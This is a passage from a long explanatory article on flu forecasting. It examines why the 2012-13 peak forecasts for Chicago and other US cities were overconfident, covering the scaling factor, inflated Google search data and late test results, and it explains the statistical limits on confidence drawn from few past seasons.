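If a more virulent strain doubles the chance that an infected person sees a doctor, γ halves, for instance from 5 to 2.5. But the formula is hard to take literally, because a value of 5 would mean that people with flu are only a fifth as likely to see a doctor as people in general. In practice, γ is a constant tuned to make ILI+ fit the model, and it doesn't measure how people behave when they are ill. The formula gives only the direction in which to adjust γ in a more virulent season.

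To choose a new value, Shaman and colleagues repeated the forecasts of 11 January with factors of 1, 2, 2.5 and 3. Of the twelve cities they followed most closely, only Atlanta and Miami seemed to have peaked already, Atlanta in week 51 and Miami in week 50. They chose a factor of 2.5 and called the choice "guess work". It put both peaks in week 51, which was right for Atlanta and one week late for Miami.

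The choice of factor rested on little evidence. A factor of 3 also came within a week in both cities, and the old factor of 5 had failed only in Atlanta. A factor of 2 looked worse because it gave Miami a possible second, larger peak in week 3. Shaman and colleagues admitted that such a peak could happen, and Miami's flu did rise again, peaking in week 2. This meant that one of the two cities they had used to choose the factor hadn't yet peaked when they chose it.

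The new forecasts still used the percentages calculated for a factor of 5. The group could have recalculated them by running hindcasts with a factor of 2.5, but nearly all the winters in those hindcasts were less virulent, and the group doubted that the new percentages would be sensible either.

### Seattle with five scaling factors

Seattle is an example of how much depended on this number. The Seattle forecasts all date from 11 January and use the same observations. The city's ILI+ peaked in week 4.

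| Scaling factor | Predicted peak | Confidence | Within a week of the peak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Week 5 | 5-35% | Yes |
| 2 | Week 3 | 50-60% | Yes |
| 2.5 | Week 3 | 50-60% | Yes |
| 3 | Week 2 | 50-85% | No |
| 5 | Week 1 or 2 | 80-99% | No |

With a larger factor, the predicted peak came earlier and the confidence rose, until the forecast was wrong and rated nearly certain. Lead time probably explains most of the rise, since a peak in week 5 was four weeks away and a peak in week 1 was already in the latest data. A factor that is too high therefore makes the predicted peak too early, and an earlier predicted peak gets a higher percentage from the table.

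The other cities followed a similar pattern. This table compares the 11 January forecasts with the peaks that Shaman and colleagues later listed for eleven of the twelve cities.

| City | Forecast with factor 5 | Forecast with factor 2.5 | Observed peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Week 1 (80-99%) | Week 3 (30-60%) | Week 4 |
| San Francisco | Week 1 (80-99%) | Week 3 or 4 (35-56%) | Week 4 |
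| Seattle | Week 1 or 2 (80-99%) | Week 3 (50-60%) | Week 4 |
| Denver | Week 1 (90-99%) | Week 2 (15-60%) | Week 3 |
| Dallas | Week 50 (65-90%) | Week 52 (80-95%) | Week 3 |
| Houston | Week 51 (70-95%) | Week 1 (70-99%) | Week 3 |
| Miami | Week 51 (65-99%) | Week 51 (50-99%) | Week 2 |
| St. Louis | Week 50 or 51 (65-99%) | Week 52 (55-99%) | Week 2 |
| Chicago | Week 50 (90-99%) | Week 51 (55-95%) | Week 1 |
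| New York | Week 52 (75-99%) | Week 1 (75-99%) | Week 1 |
| Atlanta | Week 49 or 50 (5-95%) | Week 51 (80-90%) | Week 52 |

With a factor of 5, only the New York forecast was right. The stated confidences add up to about 8 expected correct forecasts using the lowest figure for each city, and nearly 11 using the highest. The shortfall is very large, even though eleven cities in the same winter are not independent tests.

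With a factor of 2.5, six of the eleven forecasts were right, but the borrowed percentages were a poor guide to which ones. All five wrong forecasts had an upper figure of 95% or more, while four of the six right ones had an upper figure of 60% or less. Those four were for western cities where flu had not yet peaked, so they counted as difficult in the table. Chicago's forecast was wrong with either factor.

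### The evaluation of 108 cities

Shaman and colleagues published their evaluation in December 2013. It covers 108 cities because Google stopped publishing estimates for seven of the original 115 during the season. For each city and week, they ran 150 ensembles with a factor of 2.5 and counted how many predicted the peak to within a week.

Across all cities, 19% of these predictions were right on 30 November, 32% on 14 December, 63% on 4 January and 74% on 8 February. Most cities peaked in weeks 2 to 4, so the 4 January predictions came before most of the peaks. Their 63% accuracy was also nearly twice that of the best alternative the group tried, which based its predictions on past seasons. Columbia University's *First Real-Time Flu Forecast Successful* announced that the forecasters had reliably predicted the timing of the season up to nine weeks ahead.

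Accuracy varied enormously between cities. All 150 predictions were right in each of the first twelve weeks for Birmingham, Alabama, and Kansas City, while none were right in any of those weeks for Chicago, Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, New Orleans and Indianapolis. The last of these forecasts date from 15 February, when a graph of the data clearly showed that flu had peaked in January, yet the overall score was still only 73%.

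A likely reason is that some cities had more flu than the model could represent. Shaman and colleagues added up each city's scaled weekly ILI+ to estimate the season's infections in a model population of 100,000. With the same scaling factor of 2.5, no city had exceeded 70,000 infections in any of the seven past seasons. In 2012-13, 60 of the 108 cities did, and 17 exceeded 100,000, the model's entire population. The model generally underestimated the size of outbreaks in such cities. With the original factor of 5, these totals double, so the same 60 cities would each have had more than 140,000 infections.

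The 11 January forecasts tended to be less accurate in cities with a higher total ILI+ for the season (r = −0.30). This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0019), but total ILI+ accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy between cities (r² = 0.09). Forecasts were also more accurate for cities that peaked late, perhaps because the model had more weeks of data to learn from.

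### Where the percentages held and where they failed

The evaluation also compares hit rates with the confidence that the hindcasts implied. With the national table, the match depended on lead time.

| Predicted peak | Hit rate compared with stated confidence |
|---|---|
| 7-9 weeks ahead | Much better |
| 4-6 weeks ahead | About the same |
| 1-3 weeks ahead | Better at medium spread, worse at very low and high spread |
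| Already past | Mostly worse |

The middle of this table is good evidence for the method. When the runs predicted a peak five weeks away and the logarithm of their variance was 2, they were right about half the time, slightly more often than in the hindcasts. So the season's severity did not lower the percentages everywhere.

The percentages were least accurate for forecasts that the peak had passed, which was also where they were highest. In 2012-13 the group issued too many of these forecasts, and ILI+ kept rising afterward. When a model predicts peaks too early, more of its forecasts fall into this category and so receive the highest confidence in the table.

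The regional and city tables did worse than the national one. Forecasts 4-6 weeks ahead matched their regional percentages in the Mountain, Pacific and West South Central divisions, but most other combinations of region and lead time did not match. For peaks 1-3 weeks ahead, forecasts in Chicago, Dallas, Houston, Memphis and St. Louis were correct less often than all three tables indicated, while forecasts in New York were correct more often. Shaman and colleagues concluded that the national table was the best guide to how reliable a forecast would be. Part of its success must come from averaging New York's better results with worse ones from cities like Chicago, where the national percentages were still too high.

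### What the switch to 2.5 does to the evidence

The published evaluation covers only forecasts made with a factor of 2.5. The percentages that readers saw in December and January, including Chicago's 90-99%, came from forecasts made with a factor of 5, so the evaluation doesn't test them. Its hindcasts also appear to use 2.5, so its table of confidences differs from the one the group used that winter.

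According to the paper, the group ran factors from 2 to 15 in real time and kept the forecasts with a factor of 5 on file for anyone who wanted to analyse them. The forecasts with 2.5 were therefore not created afterwards. But the group decided to focus on them only after seeing the factor of 5 fail, so nobody reading the forecasts on 30 November could have known which set to believe.

This objection doesn't apply to forecasts made from 18 January onwards, because the group had already identified 2.5 as the better factor. Those forecasts scored between 66% and 74%. But week 2 had ended by then and week 4 ended on 26 January, so the peak was close or already past in most cities. The more impressive results came from forecasts made several weeks before the peak, for which the group chose the factor with some hindsight.

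The paper doesn't give a score for all 108 cities with a factor of 5, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the eleven cities in the table above give a rough idea. On 11 January, the factor of 2.5 was right in six of the eleven, or 55%, fairly close to the 64% for all cities that week. The factor of 5 was right in only one, so unless those cities were very unusual, the original forecasts would have scored far below 64% nationally.

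### Late test results

Shaman and colleagues considered three explanations for the early predictions, and late test results are the easiest to check. For weeks 47 to 52, they compared the first published share of positive flu tests in nine census divisions with the share as revised a week later. The revised share was higher in 46 of 54 cases. In New England, the figure for week 51 rose from 28% to 50%. Positive results seemed to take longer to arrive than negative ones, which made the latest week look too low, as if flu were already declining. On 28 December, this made flu seem to have peaked in week 50 in Dallas, Houston and Memphis, but a week later the revised figures for week 51 were higher.

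To measure the effect, Shaman and colleagues repeated the forecast of 28 December using the revised test results and changing nothing else. The predicted peak changed in six of the twelve cities. It was a week later in St. Louis, Seattle and Memphis, half a week later in Los Angeles and Houston, and half a week earlier in New York.

Chicago and Dallas were not among the six. The prediction for Dallas stayed the same even though the share of positive tests in its division had doubled. The prediction for Los Angeles shifted, although the share in its division had barely changed. Late results clearly made the forecasts less stable, but no prediction shifted by more than a week. The predictions made on 28 December were three weeks early for Chicago and five weeks early for Dallas.

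### Inflated search data

By December flu was leading the national television news, and Boston later declared a public health emergency, so healthy people may have been searching for flu symptoms too. Those searches would have inflated the illness rates that Shaman and colleagues took from Google Flu Trends. The first version of the 11 January report showed a serious bias, partly because of an error in handling the CDC's figures. In the corrected version, Google's estimates were somewhat high in most regions, with signs of a growing bias during December in a few, including the one that contains Chicago.

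*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with doctors' reports over ten seasons. In 2012-13, Google's national figure peaked at 10.6% of visits, against 6.1% in the CDC's data, and it peaked three weeks later. Google's estimate of the season's illness above the normal background level was 2.68 times the CDC's. In the seven seasons used to calibrate the forecasters' percentages, Google's national peak had always been within two weeks of the CDC's.

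*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) reports a mean squared error of 5.85 for 2012-13, compared with 0.27 to 0.55 in the five other seasons studied. The typical error was therefore about 2.4 percentage points in 2012-13 and 0.5 to 0.7 in the other seasons. The paper also shows that a correction based on the previous three weeks of Google and CDC data would have removed about 80% of the 2012-13 error.

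An inflated figure leads the model to overestimate how many people have been infected, so it predicts an early peak. If the inflation keeps growing, it also delays the peak in the data. Both effects widen the gap between the predicted and observed peaks.

Shaman and colleagues tested this by forecasting flu in ten large regions of the country, first with Google's illness rates and then with the CDC's. With Google's rates, accuracy fell from 85% in week 48 to 47% in week 4, as the inflation grew. With the CDC's rates, accuracy was lowest in week 52, at 60%, and reached 90% in week 5. The comparison is imperfect because the group ran the forecasts for weeks 47 to 52 later, with data it downloaded after week 1. But both sets of forecasts covered the same outbreak, so the January drop must have come largely from Google's search data.

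### How virulent was the season?

The virulence explanation requires that a larger share of infected people saw a doctor than in earlier winters. This can't be checked directly because nobody counted infections, and the CDC's other measures are mixed. CDC's *Influenza Activity* (2013) reports that 191 per 100,000 people aged 65 and over were hospitalized with flu, two and a half times the previous high in a record that began in 2005-06. But flu-like illness peaked at 6.1% of doctor visits, barely above the 6.0% of 2007-08, one of the seven seasons in the forecasters' record. CDC's *Summary of the 2012-2013 Influenza Season* reports that pneumonia and flu peaked at 9.9% of deaths, about the same as the 10% of 2003-04, another season in the forecasters' record. The CDC called the season "moderately severe".

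The winter was bad, and exceptionally so for older people, but doctors' reports do not put it far outside the record. Much of what looked unprecedented in the forecasters' data came from Google's estimates. In the regional comparison, ILI+ based on those estimates averaged 1.61 times ILI+ based on the CDC's over the season. If that ratio held in every city, a city would have needed a total of about 113,000 to exceed 70,000 on the CDC's scale. Only 17 cities reached even 100,000, so at most 17 would have passed the old maximum, instead of 60. Google's estimates were also too high in 2011-12, according to *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), but that winter was so mild that it is unlikely to have set the maximum.

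The improvement with a factor of 2.5 doesn't show whether a larger share of infected people saw a doctor or the search data were too high. Halving the factor corrects equally well for a doubling of that share and for search data that are twice as high as they should be, because the model receives only the product of the factor and the search data.

Chicago's forecast would probably have failed even with better data. In the CDC-based figures, ILI+ peaked in week 52 in every region except the one that includes California, where it peaked in week 4. If each city had peaked with its region, the 11 January forecasts that used a factor of 5 would have been right for Denver, Houston and Miami as well as New York. Those for Los Angeles, San Francisco, Atlanta, Dallas and Chicago would still have been wrong. For Chicago, the group was 90-99% confident of a peak in week 50, but flu in the surrounding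 region kept rising for another two weeks.

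## Why can percentages that held in past seasons fail in a worse one?

A forecast's stated confidence is based on past errors, so it misleads when new errors follow a different pattern. In a severe season, the errors may be more scattered. Forecasts may also be repeatedly too low. A simple calculation shows how much either change reduces the share of outcomes that fall within a forecast range.

Suppose a forecaster's past errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. The 90% range then extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the forecast. If the forecaster keeps that range when the errors change, these are the results:

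| Errors this season | Outcomes inside the range | Above it | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the past | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Shifted up by one standard deviation | 74% | 26% | 0.4% |
| Spread doubled | 59% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Both | 53% | 37% | 9% |

Doubling the spread reduces coverage more than the shift does, but the shift may be worse for a hospital. It raises the chance of having more patients than the top of the range from 5% to 26%, and almost none of the misses are harmless ones, with fewer patients than the bottom of the range.

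### Errors grow with the outbreak

Flu spreads by multiplication, so a small error in the expected growth rate can become a large error in the predicted number of patients. Suppose a forecaster expects weekly hospital admissions to grow by 20% a week, but they grow by 30%. If admissions start at 1,000, the forecast for four weeks later is 2,074 and the outcome is 2,856, a miss of 782. If they start at 5,000, the same error in the growth rate produces a miss of 3,913.

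The two errors are equal on a logarithmic scale, which measures ratios. Each outcome is 38% above its forecast, so each error is log(1.38), or 0.32. If a forecaster predicts growth equally well in small and large outbreaks, errors on the log scale will stay about the same size, while errors in the number of patients will grow in proportion to the outbreak.

Real forecasts come close to this. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, examined forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. They used the weighted interval score, which measures how far a forecast's ranges are from the outcome, with lower scores being better. They fitted the relationship:

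$$\text{score} = e^{\alpha} \times (\text{median forecast})^{\beta}$$

If β were 0, errors would be the same size in small and large outbreaks, and if it were 1, they would grow in proportion to the size of the outbreak. The estimates of β were between 0.83 and 0.89, depending on the lead time and whether the forecast was for cases or deaths. When Bosse and colleagues took logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them, the score hardly depended on the size of the outbreak and fell slightly as the numbers rose.

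If errors grow with an exponent β of 0.83 to 0.89, their spread rises by 78-85% when an outbreak is twice as large as those in the record. Assuming normal errors, a fixed-width range that covered 90% of past outcomes then covers only 62-65%. If errors grow in exact proportion to outbreak size (β = 1), coverage falls to the 59% in the table above.

According to the CDC, the rate of hospitalization with confirmed flu was 8.7 per 100,000 people in 2011-12 and 102.9 in 2017-18, almost twelve times as high. A forecast range that always spans the same number of patients can't suit both seasons.

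Size doesn't explain all of the extra error. High incidence is also harder to forecast, according to *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, a 2020 review. Both effects appear in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024), which scores the CDC's combined forecast of hospital admissions, the median of many teams' forecasts. From the small 2021-22 season to the larger one that followed, the combined forecast's average error score rose nearly fourfold, from 13.86 to 51.72. On the log scale it rose by a third, from 0.33 to 0.44. A simple baseline, which assumes that next week will be like this week, got worse by almost half on the log scale. Admissions were probably changing faster in 2022-23, which would have made them harder to predict at any size. The comparison is rough because scoring in 2021-22 began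 only in late February.

The logarithm is not right for every disease either. *Phenomenological forecasting of disease incidence using heteroskedastic Gaussian processes* (2017), a study of dengue, found that it evened out the errors in large outbreaks but exaggerated the fluctuations in quiet weeks, and that a square root worked better overall. If the spread of errors grows with the square root of the outbreak's size, a range of fixed width that covered 90% of outcomes will cover only about 76% when the outbreak doubles. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) also points out that log errors count a given percentage miss equally at low and high incidence, although it matters less at low incidence.

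### A larger share of the sick get counted

Larger errors of this kind can go in either direction, but a change in who gets tested pushes all the errors the same way.

In 2017, eastern Australia had far more confirmed flu cases than its forecasters had thought possible. *Anatomy of a seasonal influenza epidemic forecast* describes the weekly forecasts that Moss, Zarebski and colleagues made for five cities that year. Their model assumes that a fixed share of infected people become confirmed cases, and they chose the share that had worked best in hindcasts. This share serves the same purpose as the scaling factor in the Chicago forecasts.

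As cases exceeded every expectation, the group multiplied this share by four, so the same number of cases represented a quarter as many infections. Like a scaling factor that is too high, the original share had made the predicted peak too early and too small.

The new share made the predicted peak weeks much more accurate, but Moss and colleagues introduced it only two to five weeks before the peaks. They relied on expert opinion and had no strong evidence against multiplying by three or five instead.

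Better evidence came from Flutracking, a weekly online survey that asks volunteers whether they have had a fever and cough and whether they had a flu test. This comparison uses figures from *Accounting for Healthcare-Seeking Behaviours and Testing Practices in Real-Time Influenza Forecasts* (Moss, Zarebski and colleagues, 2019). The survey rows are for New South Wales, and the last row is for Sydney, its capital.

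| | 2016 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with new flu-like illness in an average week | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.1 times |
| Share of those ill who reported a flu test | 2.8% | 6.4% | 2.3 times |
| Confirmed flu cases over the season | 25,613 | 71,752 | 2.8 times |

A 1.1-fold rise in illness and a 2.3-fold rise in testing multiply to about 2.5, which accounts for most of the increase in confirmed cases. The test figures are uncertain because they come from an average of 5 tests a week in 2016 and 14 in 2017. The survey also counts illness from any virus, so flu itself may have risen more than the first row suggests. 2017 was also severe by other measures, with high rates of hospitalization and death. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these figures that infections nearly tripled.

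Moss and colleagues then reran the 2017 forecasts, adjusting the share each week according to the survey. They had set the strength of the adjustment using only the 2014 to 2016 seasons. The forecasts improved in Sydney, Brisbane and Melbourne but got worse in Perth. The Perth result fits the explanation fairly well, because 40-60% of the cases in its data were hospital patients, and people that ill seek care regardless of news coverage. The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because it used complete case counts from after the season.

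A percentage from past seasons is little help here. In ordinary winters the true share is sometimes above the assumed share and sometimes below it, so hindcasts err in both directions. In a frightening winter the true share may rise everywhere at once, which would make every city's forecast wrong in the same direction for months. Averaging over more cities doesn't correct an error they all share. The shifted row of the first table shows this case.

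### The simulations run into the model's limits

The method behind the Chicago forecast treats agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy. This is usually reasonable, because runs converge as more data rule out the alternatives. But runs can also agree because they have all reached the limit of what the model allows.

A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg will read 150 kg every time a 170 kg man steps on it, so getting that reading ten times doesn't make it any more likely that he weighs 150 kg.

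An epidemic model may limit its estimate of susceptible people to the size of the population. In an invented city of 100,000 people, inflated reports might imply that 110,000 were susceptible in autumn. Without the limit, the runs' estimates would scatter around 110,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000. If the model lowers every estimate above 100,000 to that number, about 84% of the runs end up with exactly 100,000, and the standard deviation falls to about 2,600. The runs then have nearly the same number of people left to infect, so their peaks will tend to fall close together. A table built on milder winters gives this narrow spread a high confidence, although the forecaster has learned nothing about when flu will peak.

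Limits on other quantities can do the same. If the model allows a contagiousness of at most 4 but 5 would fit the data best, the runs will cluster near 4.

The evidence that this happened in 2012-13 is indirect. In some cities, scaled illness exceeded the model's total population, and Shaman and colleagues suspected that the runs agreed too closely. Runs pushed up against that population limit would agree closely, but filter divergence could also explain the agreement, and it can happen in a mild winter.

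### Past curves pull the forecast towards an ordinary peak

The past seasons used to build a forecast can limit what it can predict. For 2017, Moss and colleagues changed how they chose the simulations that began each season. They summarised the timing and size of past peaks as a joint normal distribution. They then drew random settings for the model, simulated the epidemic that each set would produce, and kept it with a probability that depended on how well its peak matched past ones. Before the season took off, the forecasts could therefore include only epidemics much like earlier ones. This made the early forecasts of peak timing both accurate and narrower than those in 2016. But case counts then rose higher than any of the chosen simulations could produce.

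Statistical models that don't simulate infections can have the same weakness. In 2024-25, Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon group, used a model that blends two forecasts of hospital admissions. One continues the trend of the last four weeks, and the other uses the levels seen at the same time of year in past seasons. The weight on past seasons increases with lead time and towards the ends of the range of predicted values, from 0.5% for the median of the shortest forecast to 90% for the 1% and 99% points of the longest.

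Suppose the trend puts the 99% point at 9,000 admissions and past seasons put it at 5,000. The blended figure is 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 9,000, or 5,400. The top of the range is meant to include extreme outcomes, but 90% of its weight here comes from winters in which the extreme outcome didn't happen.

In its review of the season, Delphi found that this blend was competitive while flu was rising but lost accuracy at the peak and afterwards, probably because flu activity was higher and lasted longer than in earlier seasons. In a few sample forecasts, Delphi's models also predicted the downturn far too early. Good models from other teams did too, so the blend can't be the only cause.

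Forecasters often strengthen the pull toward typical seasons by leaving unusual ones out of the training data. Delphi removed 2020-21 and 2021-22 as unusually large or small. Flu was very quiet in both, so removing them probably didn't lower the forecasts, but it made the remaining seasons more alike.

Newer methods still depend on the examples they are trained on. In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) treat a flu season as a picture, with weeks along one side and states along the other, and use an image-generating technique to fill in the missing part. They trained their model on 20 real examples and 1,240 simulated ones. When they hid the first part of Florida's 2023-24 season, the model failed to reconstruct it because Florida had far more flu than its neighbours. Training on a mixture of real and simulated seasons gave better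 forecasts than training on either kind alone, but Lemaitre and Lessler conclude that the variety and realism of the training data still limit performance.

### An average can hide the worst winter

A record can have all of these problems and still look perfect, even if the worst season is less bad than in the earlier example of ten winters. If a forecaster makes 100 forecasts a season, and the 90% ranges contain 94% of outcomes in nine seasons and 54% in the tenth, the average is still exactly 90%. The forecaster misses 54 times across the first nine winters and 46 times in the last one.

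A forecaster can unintentionally produce a record that averages 90% coverage but falls short in severe winters. If the ranges are too narrow on average, the obvious fix is to widen them all until average coverage reaches 90%. Coverage in ordinary winters then exceeds 90%, which offsets the shortfall in the average, but the ranges are still too narrow for people relying on them in a severe winter.

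The same thing happens within a season. Suppose flu is quiet for 24 weeks, when the ranges contain 97% of outcomes, and near its peak for 6 weeks, when they contain 62%. The average is again 90%. If a worse season stays near its peak for 12 of the 30 weeks, coverage falls to 83%, even though the percentages for quiet weeks and peak weeks haven't changed.

The contrast can be much sharper in practice. Mathis and colleagues report that in 2022-23 the 95% ranges of the CDC's combined forecast contained 81% of outcomes overall, but only 29% in the worst week for one-week-ahead forecasts. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* also reports the lowest coverage at the peak, in a season when the combined forecast did well overall. Poor coverage at the peak is therefore not limited to severe winters, and a forecaster could find it in the hindcasts by checking the peak weeks separately.

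Averaging also hides the direction of errors. Rumack and colleagues warn about models that underestimate change, so their forecasts are too low before the peak and too high after it. These errors can cancel over a whole season, but a hospital preparing for the peak faces only the low forecasts.

### Peak size suffers more than peak timing

Almost everything above directly affects the predicted size of the peak, but not its timing. More patients don't by themselves make a peak earlier or later, and a taller curve doesn't make a "within one week" target harder to hit. Severity makes timing forecasts worse by causing errors in the model, for instance when the model counts extra testing as extra infections and runs out of susceptible people.

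In Australia in 2017, for example, the epidemics were enormous but peaked at about the usual time of year, so someone who ignored the case counts and named the usual week would have done well. Moss and colleagues suggest using the usual timing to correct forecasts. When the predicted peak moves away from the usual dates, forecasters would adjust the assumed share of infections that become cases until the peak moves back. That would have pushed the 2017 forecasts in the right direction, but it would fail in a year when flu comes early.

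The size of the peak is harder to predict than its timing, even in ordinary seasons. Moss and colleagues explain that a small change in contagiousness, or in the share of infections that become cases, can substantially change the height of the peak. They expect good predictions of size only two or three weeks ahead, and in 2017 all their size forecasts were too low. Their earlier work, *Forecasting influenza outbreak dynamics in Melbourne from Internet search query surveillance data*, had also found size much harder to predict. Timing was easier to predict for other infections too. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026), a study of hospitals in Santiago, Chile, often predicted the date of the peak more than a month ahead, but its predictions of size typically became reliable only about ten days before.

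### When a severe season is easier to forecast

A large outbreak is also easier to measure. If cases arise independently, a weekly count of 100 varies by about 10% by chance, and a count of 10,000 by about 1%. Real counts vary more because cases come in clusters and laboratories report late, but the relative noise still tends to shrink as numbers grow. A model that follows the data closely may therefore estimate the growth rate more accurately in a severe season than in a mild one. In 2012-13, the national percentages matched outcomes well for peaks four to six weeks ahead, despite the problems elsewhere.

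A forecast's range can also change width during a season. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes flu forecasts whose ranges became very wide around the peak. Over the season, the 95% ranges for up to 28 days ahead contained 99.6% of the observations. They were wider than necessary, which makes them less useful for planning, but they didn't fail when flu was at its worst.

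The strongest evidence that the percentages can hold in a severe season comes from the United States. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) found that the average error of the CDC's combined forecast for states and territories rose from 66 admissions in 2023-24 to 110 in the severe season of 2024-25. Coverage of its 95% ranges fell only from 92.1% to 91.4%, so the ranges must have widened nearly enough to match the larger errors. For the same two seasons, however, Lemaitre and Lessler found that coverage of the combined forecast's 90% ranges fell from 86% to 76%.

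## How high a confidence can a handful of past seasons support?

Shaman's group made about 3.9 million hindcasts of only seven winters, so most of them are repetition. The 125 ensembles for one city and season use the same data, and forecasts made a week apart use nearly the same data. If the model happens to suit one Chicago winter, that winter can add hundreds of successes to the city's table, so a hit rate of 99% may come from only seven outbreaks.

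Seven outbreaks can't establish a figure that high. If the winters were independent, a method with a true hit rate of 70% would still have about an 8% chance of getting all seven early-January predictions right (0.7^7 = 0.082).

### Why extra cities add so little

Cities often have the same virus in a given winter. *The Geographic Synchrony of Seasonal Influenza* (Schanzer, Langley and colleagues, 2011) covers ten seasons in Canada and the United States. In six of them, a single strain made up at least 80% of the influenza A samples that laboratories characterised in each country. In each of those six seasons, the US regions reached the midpoints of their epidemics within three to five weeks of one another. From season to season, the timing ranged over about 13 weeks.

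Cities partly share immunity, because the same strains have usually passed through most of the country in earlier winters. National news can send people to the doctor everywhere at once. Shaman's group also used one scaling factor for every city, so a factor that was too high for the season was too high almost everywhere. With a factor of 5, the 11 January forecasts missed the peak in ten of the eleven cities, each time by predicting it too early.

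Different places also tend to have severe seasons in the same years. In *Modeling and Statistical Analysis of the Spatio-Temporal Patterns of Seasonal Influenza*, yearly totals of flu-like illness in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem have correlations of 0.92 and 0.91 with Israel's national total, partly because the national total includes both cities. Even data from another country may add little new information. Over 26 winters, the median gap between the US and French peaks was half a week, according to *Influenza Epidemics in the United States, France, and Australia, 1972–1997*, although in some years it was six to eight weeks.

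A standard formula for the variance of an average shows what this does to a hit rate. If the results for any two cities in the same winter have a correlation of ρ, and separate winters are independent, then a hit rate from m cities and n winters is about as precise as one from this many independent forecasts:

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Forecasts for 115 cities over seven winters give 805 results. If the correlation between cities within a winter, ρ, is 0.1, those results are equivalent to about 65 independent forecasts. At 0.5 they are equivalent to 14, and at 0.9 to fewer than 8. The true correlation in 2012-13 was clearly below 1, since the forecasts were consistently right for Birmingham and consistently wrong for Chicago. Adding cities makes the average over the seven winters steadier, but it can't show how the model performs in a kind of winter that isn't among the seven.

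### The chance of a record season

To apply past results to a new season, forecasters usually assume exchangeability. Wieczorek (2023), in *Design-based conformal prediction*, defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it would not change its joint probability distribution. For flu, this means any ordering of the past seasons and the new one was equally likely. The seasons don't have to be independent or equally severe.

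This assumption is enough to calculate the chance of a record. Take n past seasons and the next one, and suppose that no two are exactly the same size. One of these n + 1 seasons must be the largest, and under exchangeability each is equally likely to be it. The chance that it is the next one is therefore:

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With seven past seasons, the chance that the next season will break the record is 12.5%, and with two it is 33%. By the same reasoning, the chance that at least one of the next m seasons will break the record set in n past seasons is m/(n + m), so a forecaster with seven past seasons has an even chance of seeing a new high within the next seven.

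Delphi's forecasters had effectively two seasons of training data before the severe winter. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, explain that their hospital data began in 2020 and that they dropped the first two seasons. The 2024-25 season was the worst in 15 years. A season has a 1 in 15 chance of being the worst of 15 but a 1 in 3 chance of being the worst of three, so a new high in the hospital data should not have been a great surprise.

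The formula does not predict how far a season will exceed the old maximum. In Pennsylvania, flu hospitalizations peaked at 1,299 in 2022-23, 933 in 2023-24 and 4,318 in 2024-25. In November 2024, Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues asked public health officials to predict the 2024-25 peak (*Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, 2025). One official reasoned that "Prior flu seasons have peaks around 1K in January". Together, the officials gave the eventual outcome a 5% probability, and a simple computer model gave it 7%.

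Real flu seasons are only roughly exchangeable. Shemetov and Weber note that emergency department data showed a less extreme increase in 2024-25 than hospital data did, so a change in hospital reporting may explain part of the rise. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) rejects conformal prediction, which relies on exchangeability, because every epidemic season is different. But a forecaster who applies a hit rate from past seasons to a new one needs much the same assumption.

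### The highest confidence that ranking can guarantee

Conformal prediction ranks past errors to produce a range with guaranteed coverage, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Each season contributes one absolute error. If the n past errors and the new one are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1, so it has a k/(n + 1) chance of being among the k smallest. A range that extends by the k-th smallest past error on either side of the forecast has the same chance of containing the outcome. For a confidence of 1 − α, k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number.

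With seven past seasons, the widest finite range this method gives uses the largest past error and has a confidence of 7/8, or 87.5%. For 95%, k would have to be 8, but there are only seven errors. The new error might be larger than all seven, and ranking the past errors sets no limit on how much larger, so only an infinitely wide range has the 95% guarantee. In general, the highest confidence for a finite range based on n seasons is n/(n + 1), so 95% requires at least nineteen seasons.

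A forecaster who wants separate margins above and below the forecast needs more seasons, because the new error can be higher or lower than all the past ones. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) gives a minimum of 2/α − 1 seasons, where α is 1 minus the confidence level, or 39 seasons for 95% confidence.

| Past seasons | Chance that the next is the largest | Highest confidence, equal margins | Highest confidence, separate margins |
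|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 19 | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| 39 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 95% |

Even if the model had been right about Chicago to within a week in all seven past winters, ranking would have supported a confidence of at most 87.5%, below the 90-99% that the group stated.

Using many cities doesn't remove the limit. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, compare this kind of data to test scores from several classrooms. Children in one classroom tend to resemble each other, so a child from a new classroom is not exchangeable with the children already tested. Their method gives each of the n past groups a weight of 1/(n + 1), shared equally among its members, and assigns the remaining 1/(n + 1) to an infinitely large error that represents the new group.

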